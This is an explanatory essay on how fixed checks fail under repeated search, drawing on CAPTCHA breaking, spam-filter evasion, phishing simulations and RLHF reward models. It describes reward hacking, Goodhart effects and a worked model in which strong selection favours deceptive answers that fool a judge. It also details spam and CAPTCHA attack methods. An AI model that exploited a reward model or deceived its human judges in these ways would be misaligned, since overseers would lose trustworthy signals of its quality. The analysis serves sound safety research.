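# How fast fixed human checks fail when something searches for ways past them

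## What a fixed human check is and what it means to search against it

A *fixed check* is any judge or test whose way of deciding stays the same while others try to pass it. An employee deciding whether an email is genuine is one example. If the employee trusts a fraudulent message and clicks the link, the sender gains access. A sender who fails loses almost nothing and can try again with a different message, while the employee goes on judging email in much the same way. Websites, mail providers, employers and advertisers all rely on checks of roughly this kind. Developers of AI systems have put human judgement in the same position by training models towards whatever people approve of.

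Some employers stage the email case themselves, playing the attacker and using their employees as the check. They send simulated phishing, which is email that poses as something trustworthy to win a click or a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed eight months of these simulations at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. On roughly one day a month in 2023, the hospital sent each of its more than 19,500 employees one fake message. There were ten messages in all, each with its own story, or "lure". Anyone who clicked the link had failed and immediately saw a page of anti-phishing advice, except for a control group who saw only an error message.

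### Terms

*Search* means producing many candidates and keeping, or building on, those that do best on the check. A spammer who sends a thousand variants and reuses the three that arrived is searching. So is an editor who writes four headlines and keeps the one that readers click most. Neither needs to understand why those versions worked. The hospital was measuring its staff more than searching, but its results show how much a searcher could gain by choosing among lures. The least effective drew clicks from 1–2% of recipients, and others from more than 30%. "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" according to the slides for the Black Hat security-conference talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*.

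*Feedback* is what the searcher learns from each try. It can be nothing, an accept or reject, or a graded score. Lowd and Meek compared the first two in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which innocent-looking words will disguise a message and never learns whether the guess worked. In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages to their own account behind the filter and sees which ones arrive. This yes-or-no feedback is surprisingly useful if the spammer first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, because adding a single word can then get the message through and show the spammer that the word helps.

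The *false acceptance rate* is the share of bad items that the check lets through. At the hospital, it is the share of fake emails that got a click. Spam researchers call it the false negative rate. It depends on which bad items somebody sends, as the different click rates for different lures show. It also depends on how many good items the check is allowed to block, since a filter that blocks all mail lets no spam through. Lowd and Meek set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail before they compared how much spam got past. (Some of that 10% was due to users mislabelling their own messages.) Nobody can set an employee's threshold this way, so human checks are harder to compare.

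*Time to defeat* is the time from a check's deployment until bad items pass at a stated rate, and it should be reported with that rate. A spam filter that passes half of all spam is clearly failing, but a sign-up test that passes only one bot in 100 may be just as useless if bots can try often enough. *CAPTCHA* describes bots that signed up for thousands of free email accounts every minute, and at that pace one success in a hundred is plenty. Calendar time can also make a check look strong when nobody has attacked it, so the number of tries matters as well as the date.

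*Refreshing* a check means changing or retraining it in response to what has got past it. The hospital tried to refresh its employees with an advice page, but this lowered the average failure rate by only 2%, which is a reason to treat them as close to fixed.

### Four histories

Four kinds of check have a long enough record to learn from. They differ widely in who decides and how much the searcher can see.

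| | Who or what decides | Who searches | Feedback | Tries | Refreshed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | A program that grades the answer | People who write or run solving programs | Accept or reject | Thousands a minute, unless the site limits them | Yes, when the site changes the puzzle |
| Spam filter | A statistical model trained on users' labels | Spammers | None, or accept/reject with an account behind the filter | Thousands of test messages, then mass mailings | Yes, by retraining on newly labelled mail |
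| Phishing simulation | The employee | The employer or its supplier, in the attacker's role | Click or no click | About one message per employee per month | Attempted, through training |
| Ad and headline testing | Readers, by clicking | Editors, advertisers and, lately, language models | A click rate, which is a graded score | Four or five versions at a time, over many tests | Not deliberately |

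Only phishing and ads have a human judge. A CAPTCHA tests human ability, but a machine grades it. Von Ahn and colleagues defined it as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass and current computer programs cannot. Their definition assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the test works, apart from the random choices behind each puzzle, and it rules out any test whose strength depends on a secret database or secret code. The CAPTCHA record can therefore show how long a check lasts when its rules are public and tries are nearly free, but not how easily people are fooled.

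A spam filter is trained on human labels. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes one that starts from two piles of about 4,000 messages each, spam and not spam, and counts how often each word occurs in each pile. From those counts it calculates, for every word, the probability that a message containing it is spam. It judges a new message by combining the probabilities of the fifteen words furthest from neutral, and blocks the message if the result exceeds 0.9. Graham wanted to give users two delete buttons, an ordinary one and one for spam, so that their choices would keep adding to the piles. Between updates, such a filter applies a condensed record of what people once called spam, without asking them again. AI developers use a very similar device to stand in for human approval, so spam is probably the most instructive of the four cases for AI training, even though no person reviews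 each message.

Unlike those two, phishing simulations show real people at work accepting or rejecting a known number of bad items. Their weakness is that they involve little searching for ways past the check. One message a month gives an attacker little to learn from, and a simulation offers no reward for improving the next one.

Ad testing involves real search. Upworthy, a viral-content website, ran about 32,500 headline tests between January 2013 and April 2015, with a median of four versions per test according to *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024). Editors wrote the versions, the site showed them to different visitors, and clicks determined the winner. A caching fault spoiled the random assignment in roughly 22% of the tests, according to *TEA-Time* (2026), so careful analyses drop the affected months. But ad testing has no bad items. A reader who clicks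 on an honest headline has made no mistake, so we can't compute a false acceptance rate or identify a point at which the check fails. We can measure only how much selection among versions changes people's responses. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to identifying a bad item, because it acknowledges that clicks are a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to measure well. An ad that wins clicks and sells nothing would be a bad item that passed.

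### Three causes of decline

If a check lets more through this year than last, the cause may be a search for ways past it, general progress in the attacker's tools, or reviewer fatigue.

Of the reasons a check's performance can decline, search is the one that depends on the check itself. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) distinguished it from "concept drift", in which data change over time for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Engineers already had methods for concept drift, but those methods did not allow for data that change because of the classifier. Spammers, for example, saw what filters caught and began inserting harmless words or breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. To tell whether search contributed to a decline, one can ask whether the bad items would have changed in the same way under a different check.

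For general progress, the answer to that question is yes. Machine vision improved for many reasons besides CAPTCHAs, and distorted text became easier for programs to read whether or not anyone had studied a particular site's puzzle. Von Ahn and colleagues anticipated this. They based their tests on unsolved AI problems and reasoned that if a CAPTCHA was broken, a problem would at least have been solved, and sites could switch to another. They also hoped that attackers would help solve those problems, so search and progress partly overlap in this history. *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*, in Communications of the ACM, recalls an old workaround that involved neither, the "CAPTCHA farms" where low-wage workers solved the puzzles by hand. A human passed each test, as designed, but bots still got into the site.

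Human reviewers can get worse at catching dangerous actions through fatigue, even when nobody is trying to fool them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports a test in which people reviewed an AI agent's commands. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though nobody was adapting the commands to get past them. Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for such reviewers. Strictly, a tired reviewer is no longer a fixed check, because their way of deciding has changed. Filters and CAPTCHA programs do not tire, although the volunteers who label mail for a filter might.

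Different evidence points to each of the three explanations. If a filter still blocks last year's spam as well as it did last year, any drop in its performance comes from changes in the spam. If attackers who have never met a check do well against it on their first attempt, better tools are the more likely explanation. If a reviewer recovers after a night's sleep, the cause was fatigue.

### How human approval becomes a training target

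Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error: the system tries something, receives a score called a reward, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Every try needs a score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. People can recognize one, but they are slow. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged direct human scoring too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They instead had people compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game. They then trained a second network to predict those choices and used its output as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

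The same arrangement, applied to chatbots, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Forty contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which a language model was trained to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same request. From these rankings the team trained a *reward model*, which takes a request and an answer and returns a number. Finally, the team trained the language model on about 31,000 further requests without using any human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

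A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns choices into numbers. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two outputs have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, which suits data from comparisons. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people are asked which of two outputs is better because they are inconsistent when they give absolute marks.

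To optimize against people directly, a person would have to judge every attempt, and that person has to be paid, takes seconds or minutes to answer, and gets bored. A reward model is close to ideal for a searcher because it returns a graded score each time and can be queried as often as the trainer likes. In the terms of the table, it is built from human labels, like the spam filter, gives feedback as rich as what an advertiser gets, and allows practically unlimited tries.

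Some of a reward model's mistakes are not shared by the people it imitates. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of language models that learn to repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. A person would presumably see gibberish. Lambert's other example is the long, confident answer that scores well without being more helpful, which may fool the human judge too. The score can therefore be wrong because the reward model mispredicts what people would approve of, or because what they approve of isn't actually good. *Transfer* means that an answer built to pass the reward model also passes the person. Researchers use "reward hacking" for either sort of failure; *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies it to behaviour that maximizes the stand-in score while degrading or bypassing the intended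 goal.

Developers decide how fixed a reward model is. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training and found that this stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle of new comparisons, new reward model and further training can be repeated indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on such comparisons has little data on the kinds of output the search will find. Trained reward models are also no longer the only stand-in for human judgement. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists two others, fixed rules (which check the format or whether the answer is correct) and language models that act as judges. The fixed rules leave little room for human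 judgement to be fooled.

Jiang and colleagues, at Meta, have already combined ad testing with RLHF. They took pairs of old Facebook ads that differed only in their text, treated the text with the higher click rate as the preferred answer, and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then used the reward model to train a language model, AdLlama, to write ad text. In effect, thousands of people had judged each text, far more than a contractor's comparison can offer. The team still had to add a length penalty, because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

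Experiments on training hard against a reward model often use no human judges, to save money. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual set-up, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. A large "gold" reward model stands in for the human, and a smaller one is trained to imitate it. The researchers then train against the smaller model while tracking the gold score. The resulting curves measure how far the smaller model's scores differ from the gold model's, and they treat the gold score as true quality even where it is wrong.

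## How repeated tries and selection beat a judge who never changes

An attacker can beat a fixed check without learning anything about it, simply by trying often enough. Suppose that a bad item passes with probability p and that each try is independent of the others. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a check lets through 1% of bad items, an attacker has even odds of getting at least one through in 69 tries. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises that to 693. For a small pass rate p, the number is about 0.69/p, so the attacker needs ten times as many tries to beat a check that is ten times as strict. Whether that matters depends on how fast the attacker can try. A bot that makes a thousand tries a minute gets through 693 in about 42 seconds, while a bot that the website limits to three a day needs more than seven months.

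The 69-email figure assumes that the tries are independent. A spam filter that blocks a message once will block the identical message every time, so the spammer has to vary it. People are less consistent, but they also differ from one another. If a 1% click rate means that every employee clicks one time in a hundred, 69 emails to one person work as well as one email to each of 69 people. If it means that one employee in a hundred always clicks and the rest never do, 69 emails to the same person are hardly better than one, and the attacker does better by writing to 69 different people. At the 30% click rate of the hospital's best lures, two recipients are enough for even odds.

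### Keeping the best of many

*Best-of-n* means generating n candidates and keeping the one that the judge scores highest. In a simple model of this selection, each candidate's score is its true quality plus the judge's error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, so the best of 10 candidates has an average score of about 1.54 × √2, or 2.18.

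When quality and error are normally distributed, selection raises them in proportion to their variances (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). Here the variances are equal, so half of the winning score is error, whatever n is.

| Candidates (n) | Average highest of n standard normals | Winner's score | Part that is quality | Part that is error | KL formula (nats) |
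|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 5.91 |

The winner is better than an average candidate, and it improves as n grows. But a judge without error would have found a candidate of quality 3.24 among the thousand, and anyone who treats the winning score as the winner's true quality overestimates it by 2.29. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It appears even when the candidates are equally good. If three candidates all have a quality of zero, the highest of their scores still averages 0.85.

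The same arithmetic applies to a judge with a pass mark. Suppose every item is worthless and the judge accepts scores above 2.33, which only 1% of worthless items reach. Somebody who submits the best of 100 will get it accepted 63% of the time, as the repetition formula predicts. A false acceptance rate measured on unselected items can therefore be far too low for selected ones.

### Measuring how far selection has gone

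Researchers usually measure the amount of selection by *KL divergence*, which compares how often the optimized system produces each output with how often the original did. If P(x) is the new probability of output x and Q(x) the old one, then

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)).

It is zero when nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which follows from ranks alone. Rank every possible output by its score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Before selection, all ranks u are equally likely. After selection, the winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 candidates must all rank below it. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives the formula. Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds about 2.3 nats, and a thousand candidates give a KL of just under 6 nats.

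Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the model always give the better one, a change of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps rising with n. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the n candidates almost never include duplicates, as with long texts.

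However, KL is a poor way to compare search methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect. Best-of-n samples only from the original model, while each step of reinforcement learning starts where the previous one ended.

The density also shows which of a judge's mistakes matter. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 candidates, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. Developers generally grade reward models by average accuracy, which would barely change if a serious defect were confined to that top 1%.

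### What feedback is worth

So far the searcher has only drawn candidates and kept the best. It can search far faster by building on earlier tries, if the feedback allows it.

An item with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether an email mentions a deadline or names the recipient's manager, has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If only one combination passes the check and the searcher is told only "rejected" for the others, each failed try eliminates one combination, and finding the right one takes about half a million tries on average. If the check reports on each feature separately, the searcher can settle them one at a time in at most 20 tries. If it returns only the number of correct features, the searcher needs at most 21 tries, one for the starting score and one for each feature, because changing a feature raises or lowers the score by one.

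Accept-or-reject feedback can fall anywhere between these extremes. Each answer carries at most one bit of information. Twenty answers can identify one combination in a million, but only if yes and no are about equally likely each time. A "no" that was almost certain carries almost no information, which is why Lowd and Meek's spammers benefited from starting with a message that the filter only just blocked.

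Human feedback is noisy, so the searcher needs more comparisons, but it can still test features one at a time. Suppose people prefer the version with the right feature only 60% of the time. A majority of 65 comparisons then gives the right answer 95% of the time, so 1,300 comparisons, 65 for each feature, would settle about 19 of the 20 features correctly. That is a lot of work for a person sending phishing emails but very little for a program querying a reward model. Interactions between features are a bigger obstacle. If a deadline helps only in a message from the manager, testing features separately can miss the combination, and the searcher may have to go back to trying combinations.

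### When a higher score stops meaning a better item

In the model with normal errors, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Real searches can turn out worse. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

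*Regressional* Goodhart is the same effect as the winner's curse. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches items unlike any that people had used to check the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example for reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

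Length can also illustrate *causal* Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. A searcher that pads answers raises the score by changing something that accompanies quality but does not cause it.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Spammers and phishers are also adversarial in this sense, since they choose their messages knowing that a check exists. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their experiments because they thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately.

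How bad the regressional kind gets depends on the largest errors, which lie in the tail of the distribution. Normal distributions have light tails. Of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are more than five above it. The tail of a *heavy-tailed* distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If it falls with the cube of the distance from the mean, for instance, about half of the values beyond four are also beyond five. When quality has light tails and error has heavy ones, an enormous score most likely comes from an item of ordinary quality with one enormous error. When both are normally distributed, it most likely comes from a fairly large amount of each.

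El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish weak Goodhart, where further selection is useless, from strong Goodhart, where it does harm. They found that the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates fades very slowly when errors are normally distributed, but can become negative when errors follow a power law. Their rough rule for thick-tailed errors is that selecting more narrowly than the top 14% may be counterproductive, even if score and quality have an overall correlation of 0.99.

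Gui and colleagues analysed best-of-n when quality has an upper limit and the judge's errors are independent of quality. With normal errors, the winner's quality climbs towards the limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off below the limit. With heavier tails, it rises at first and then falls back to the average of unselected candidates. A higher overall correlation between score and quality delays this fall but doesn't prevent it. In their simulations, quality fell within 512 candidates when errors had very heavy tails. In a milder heavy-tailed case it was still rising at that point, although in theory it must eventually fall. Quality that has improved so far may therefore decline if the search continues.

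Developers often try to prevent such failures by penalizing KL divergence during training, to keep the model close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail when the scoring error is heavy-tailed. If a model learns to produce an output scoring 1,000 once in every thousand tries, its average score rises by about 1. Under heavy tails, such outputs were not so rare in the original model, so the change adds little KL divergence, and getting the same rise from rarer, higher-scoring outputs adds even less. The average score can grow without limit while KL divergence shrinks towards zero and quality stays at its starting level. Best-of-n has a natural protection because it can only find outputs that the original model produces now and then. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*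 (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure for one broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. This suggests, but does not prove, that the models' errors are light-tailed rather than heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public sets of 32 answers per question and found few failures, all on coding tasks. On this evidence, moderate selection by a reward model's scores usually helps. As far as these studies show, nobody has measured the tail of human reviewers' errors in the same way.

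Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A commenter on *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, an earlier post from the research behind *Catastrophic Goodhart*, objected that a proposal containing extremely clever manipulation would not mislead an expert in the way random noise does. The objection seems right, and very little dependence is enough to cause trouble. Suppose half of all answers are honest, with quality 1, and the judge's errors on them have standard deviation 1. The other half are deceptive, with quality 0, and the judge's errors on them have standard deviation 2, because deception sometimes fails badly and sometimes works very well. The errors are normally distributed and average zero for both kinds of answer.

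| Answers scoring above | Share that are deceptive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 94% |

Selection favours honest answers when it is mild but deceptive ones when it is strong. About one answer in 83 scores above 4, so the highest-scoring of 100 will usually be deceptive. Gui and colleagues proved more generally that when a judge's errors vary most on bad items, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random, even if those errors are normally distributed.

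Making a judge more accurate can backfire. In a counterexample from *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, the judge rates unusually good and bad items correctly but makes large mistakes about ordinary ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary items that the judge overrated. If the judge made equally large mistakes about everything, selection would keep finding better items indefinitely.

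### Adding more judges

One defence is to require approval from several judges. If three judges each pass 10% of bad items and err independently, only 0.1% of bad items will get all three approvals. If the judges all make the same mistakes, 10% will still get through.

A formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

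k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. However many judges join, the value never exceeds 1/φ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven developers, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority as correct. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member.

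In the earlier model of best-of-n, averaging nine independent judges would cut the error's share of the winning score from 50% to 10%. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 would cut it only to about 31%.

Shared mistakes do even more damage when an attacker can search, because the attacker needs only items that fool every judge. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If bad items passed a unanimous panel at that rate, an attacker would have even odds of getting one through after 14 tries. If the nine models had erred independently at their individual rates, the attacker would have needed more than 17,000 tries.

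Choosing more varied models may help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, found an error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between families, but the whole panel was still worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli found almost no family effect, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. People appear to be more independent: Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4 and 5.8. That estimate drew labels from a common pool rather than tracking individual people, so it may miss some of their shared mistakes. All these figures come from ordinary items, not ones optimized to fool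 the panel.

### Judges who learn and searchers who improve

The repetition formula assumes that p stays constant, so it doesn't apply to a judge who learns. If a judge passes 1% of bad items at first but halves that rate after every try, the attacker's chance of getting through is about 2%, even with unlimited tries. Few real judges learn that fast, and a search can also move on to items the judge has learned nothing about. Refreshing a judge also fixes some errors better than others. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the reward model k times during training should improve the final result in proportion to log k, by reducing errors on unfamiliar outputs but not the loss from ordinary noise.

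Best-of-n likewise assumes that all the candidates come from the same source. A more capable searcher produces better candidates, and if that raises p from 0.1% to 1%, the attacker needs a tenth as many tries. Greater capability can also make a useful measure harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for a formal model of an AI agent, that pursuing an imperfect reward can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing the same reward causes a catastrophe.

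There is little experimental evidence on whether larger models exploit a fixed judge more. Gao and colleagues compared two language models, one five times the size of the other, and found that the larger one exploited the reward model that judged them no more than the smaller one did. But they tested only those two sizes, and they warned that the result might not hold once models could manipulate the judge on purpose.

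## How long CAPTCHAs lasted before machines solved them

For about 25 years, attackers have used steadily better tools against CAPTCHAs. In September 2000, Yahoo's chief scientist, Udi Manber, asked computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University for help against bots. Programs were advertising in Yahoo's chat rooms, and spammers were signing up for hundreds of free email accounts. The Carnegie Mellon group designed a test that required visitors to type a distorted word, and Yahoo added the test to its registration page. By September 2002, two researchers at Berkeley had written a program that passed it more than 80% of the time (Robinson, 2002, *Up to the Challenge*).

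### A puzzle that people must still be able to read

Von Ahn and colleagues, who designed the test, based it on an unsolved problem, an idea they took from cryptography. Some ciphers, for example, are secure as long as nobody can factor a very large number. In a distorted-text CAPTCHA, the website's computer picks a word, draws it and warps the picture at random. It can check the answer because it chose the word, but a program that sees only the picture has to undo the warping.

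Cryptographers can respond to a better attack by using a longer key, which takes almost no extra effort from users. CAPTCHA designers can't simply keep increasing the distortion, as von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged, because people must still be able to undo it easily. They suggested requiring people to solve several puzzles in a row instead, but people make mistakes too. One program later solved about 22% of Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles. To keep a program with that success rate from passing more than once in 10,000 attempts, a site would have to require seven correct answers in a row. A person who gets each puzzle right 90% of the time would then pass only 48% of the time.

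Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, in *The End is Nigh*, measured how much harder designers could still make CAPTCHAs for machines by 2014 before people could no longer read them. They gave paid online workers 16,000 six-letter puzzles at eight spacings, from letters just touching to letters overlapping by seven pixels, and ran their own solver on the same spacings. When the letters were close enough together to bring the solver's success rate close to zero, people could read fewer than 20% of the puzzles.

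### When a scheme counts as broken

Early designers aimed for people to pass more than 80% of the time and programs less than 0.01% of the time. Chellapilla and Simard, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, explained the second figure by comparing the cost of an automated try with the cost of hiring a person. If one automated try costs c and a program succeeds with probability p, each pass costs c/p on average. If a hired person charges h per pass, the program is cheaper whenever

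p > c/h.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore makes sense if each automated try costs a ten-thousandth of what a person would charge to solve the CAPTCHA. If tries cost more, a site can tolerate a higher success rate.

Most later research uses a looser limit. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, called a scheme broken once a program answers at least 1% of its attempts correctly. They thought 0.01% too ambitious because random guessing can beat it. Yahoo's first test drew on a list of 561 words, so a program that typed the same word every time would have passed about 0.18% of the time, 18 times the design limit. Bursztein and his colleagues also asked for a test on at least 1,000 puzzles that the program had never seen, so that one or two easy ones could not decide the result. Their own program solved at least 2% of the puzzles in 13 of the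 15 schemes they attacked and none in the other two, so any threshold from 0.01% to 2% would have given the same count of broken schemes.

Their measure counts only the puzzles that a program answers, not the ones it skips. Websites usually limit the number of attempts from each internet address, so a careful attacker skips puzzles that look difficult and saves attempts for the others.

### Distorted text

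Yahoo's test, EZ-Gimpy, showed one warped word on a cluttered background. A harder version, Gimpy, overlaid ten words in pairs and asked for any three of them. Henry Baird and Monica Chew built the first program to do well against EZ-Gimpy by modifying ordinary text-recognition software until it passed about 20% of the time. It always solved the same puzzles, so Yahoo could have defended itself by leaving those out.

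Mori and Malik, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, used a more general method. Their program picks points along the edges of a shape and records, for each one, roughly where the others lie. Warping a letter changes this description only a little, so the program can still match the letter to a clean example. One version of the program found likely letters, linked them into words from Yahoo's list and compared the best candidates more closely. It solved 158 of 191 EZ-Gimpy puzzles (83%). A second version matched whole words and solved 176 (92%). It also passed Gimpy 33% of the time, though on only 24 images. Moy and colleagues, in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, raised the EZ-Gimpy rate to 99% in 2004.

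The code that generated Yahoo's puzzles was public, as the designers had intended, so Mori and Malik could make as many as they liked and check the answers without using Yahoo's site. Yahoo could not have slowed this kind of search by limiting sign-up attempts.

Chellapilla and Simard of Microsoft attacked six CAPTCHA schemes in 2004. For each scheme, they labelled 2,500 puzzles by hand, wrote custom code to find the letters and trained a neural network to read them. They used no word lists.

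| Scheme | Letters located correctly | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 4.9% |

Yahoo had introduced the second version of its CAPTCHA only that August. It added lines and arcs as clutter and dropped dictionary words, which defeated any attack that relied on the word list. Chellapilla and Simard's program didn't use a word list, and it did better on the new version than on the old one.

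Their neural network read single letters easily, and most of the failures came from the step before, segmentation, which finds where each letter is. They concluded that designers should make segmentation as hard as possible. Microsoft adopted such a scheme for its Hotmail email service, scattering arcs among the letters so that a program would mistake the arcs for parts of letters. Hotmail had used a CAPTCHA since 2002, and Microsoft's researchers kept improving it.

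Yan and El Ahmad, in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, got past the arcs in the summer of 2007 with rules they worked out from 100 sample puzzles. Their program turned the picture black and white, cut it wherever a column had no dark pixels, and coloured each connected dark shape differently to count them. Then it removed the arcs, which were often small, lay near the border and never enclosed a loop as an A or an 8 does. Every puzzle had eight characters, so if fewer than eight shapes were left, some characters had merged. The program then worked out which shapes contained the merged characters and cut those shapes into equal parts.

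On 500 new puzzles, Yan and El Ahmad's program separated all eight characters correctly 92% of the time, in about 80 milliseconds per puzzle, but it did not read them. They assumed, from earlier research, that a neural network would read each character correctly 95% of the time, and so estimated that a bot could pass about 61% of the time (0.92 × 0.95^8). By the same reasoning, they estimated 60% for a Yahoo scheme, which Yahoo then withdrew, and 8.7% for Google's. Google's letters sometimes had gaps between them, which Google seemed to have closed by the time the paper appeared.

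The 2011 study gives a better idea of the average scheme, because its 15 CAPTCHAs came from some of the web's most popular sites rather than from a list of promising targets. Its tool, Decaptcha, broke 13 of them, with success rates from 2% on the social network Skyrock to 93% on the file-hosting site Megaupload. Small regularities helped a great deal. The tool could not detect where eBay's digits touched, but eBay always used six digits of similar width, so the tool estimated where to cut and got 43% right. Decaptcha had taken at least a year to build, but the last three schemes then took less than three hours and required no new algorithm.

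Only Google's own scheme and reCAPTCHA, a service that Google offers to other websites, resisted the tool. Google's scheme squeezed the letters together and varied their number and size, which gave the tool no basis for guessing. ReCAPTCHA's original advantage was that it used words from scanned books that text-recognition software had already failed to read, as von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues describe in *reCAPTCHA*. Even so, another team solved 40.4% of reCAPTCHA's 2011 puzzles in 2012.

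The solver in *The End is Nigh* no longer needed custom code for each scheme. It tried many ways of cutting up the picture, scored each piece by how closely it resembled known letters, and chose the answer with the most support. The researchers trained it separately on eight sets of puzzles, using the same settings and fewer than 1,000 examples for each. It solved between 5.3% (Yahoo) and 55.2% (a 2013 scheme from the Chinese search engine Baidu) of the puzzles in each set. It took about six seconds per puzzle on a laptop. People needed about 2.6 seconds to start and another second per character, or roughly eight seconds for six letters.

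Two of those schemes were redesigns, and neither was much harder for the solver than the version it replaced. Baidu switched to hollow letters, and the solver's success rate rose from 38.7% on the old puzzles to 55.2% on the new ones. ReCAPTCHA introduced stronger distortions, and the rate stayed at about 22%.

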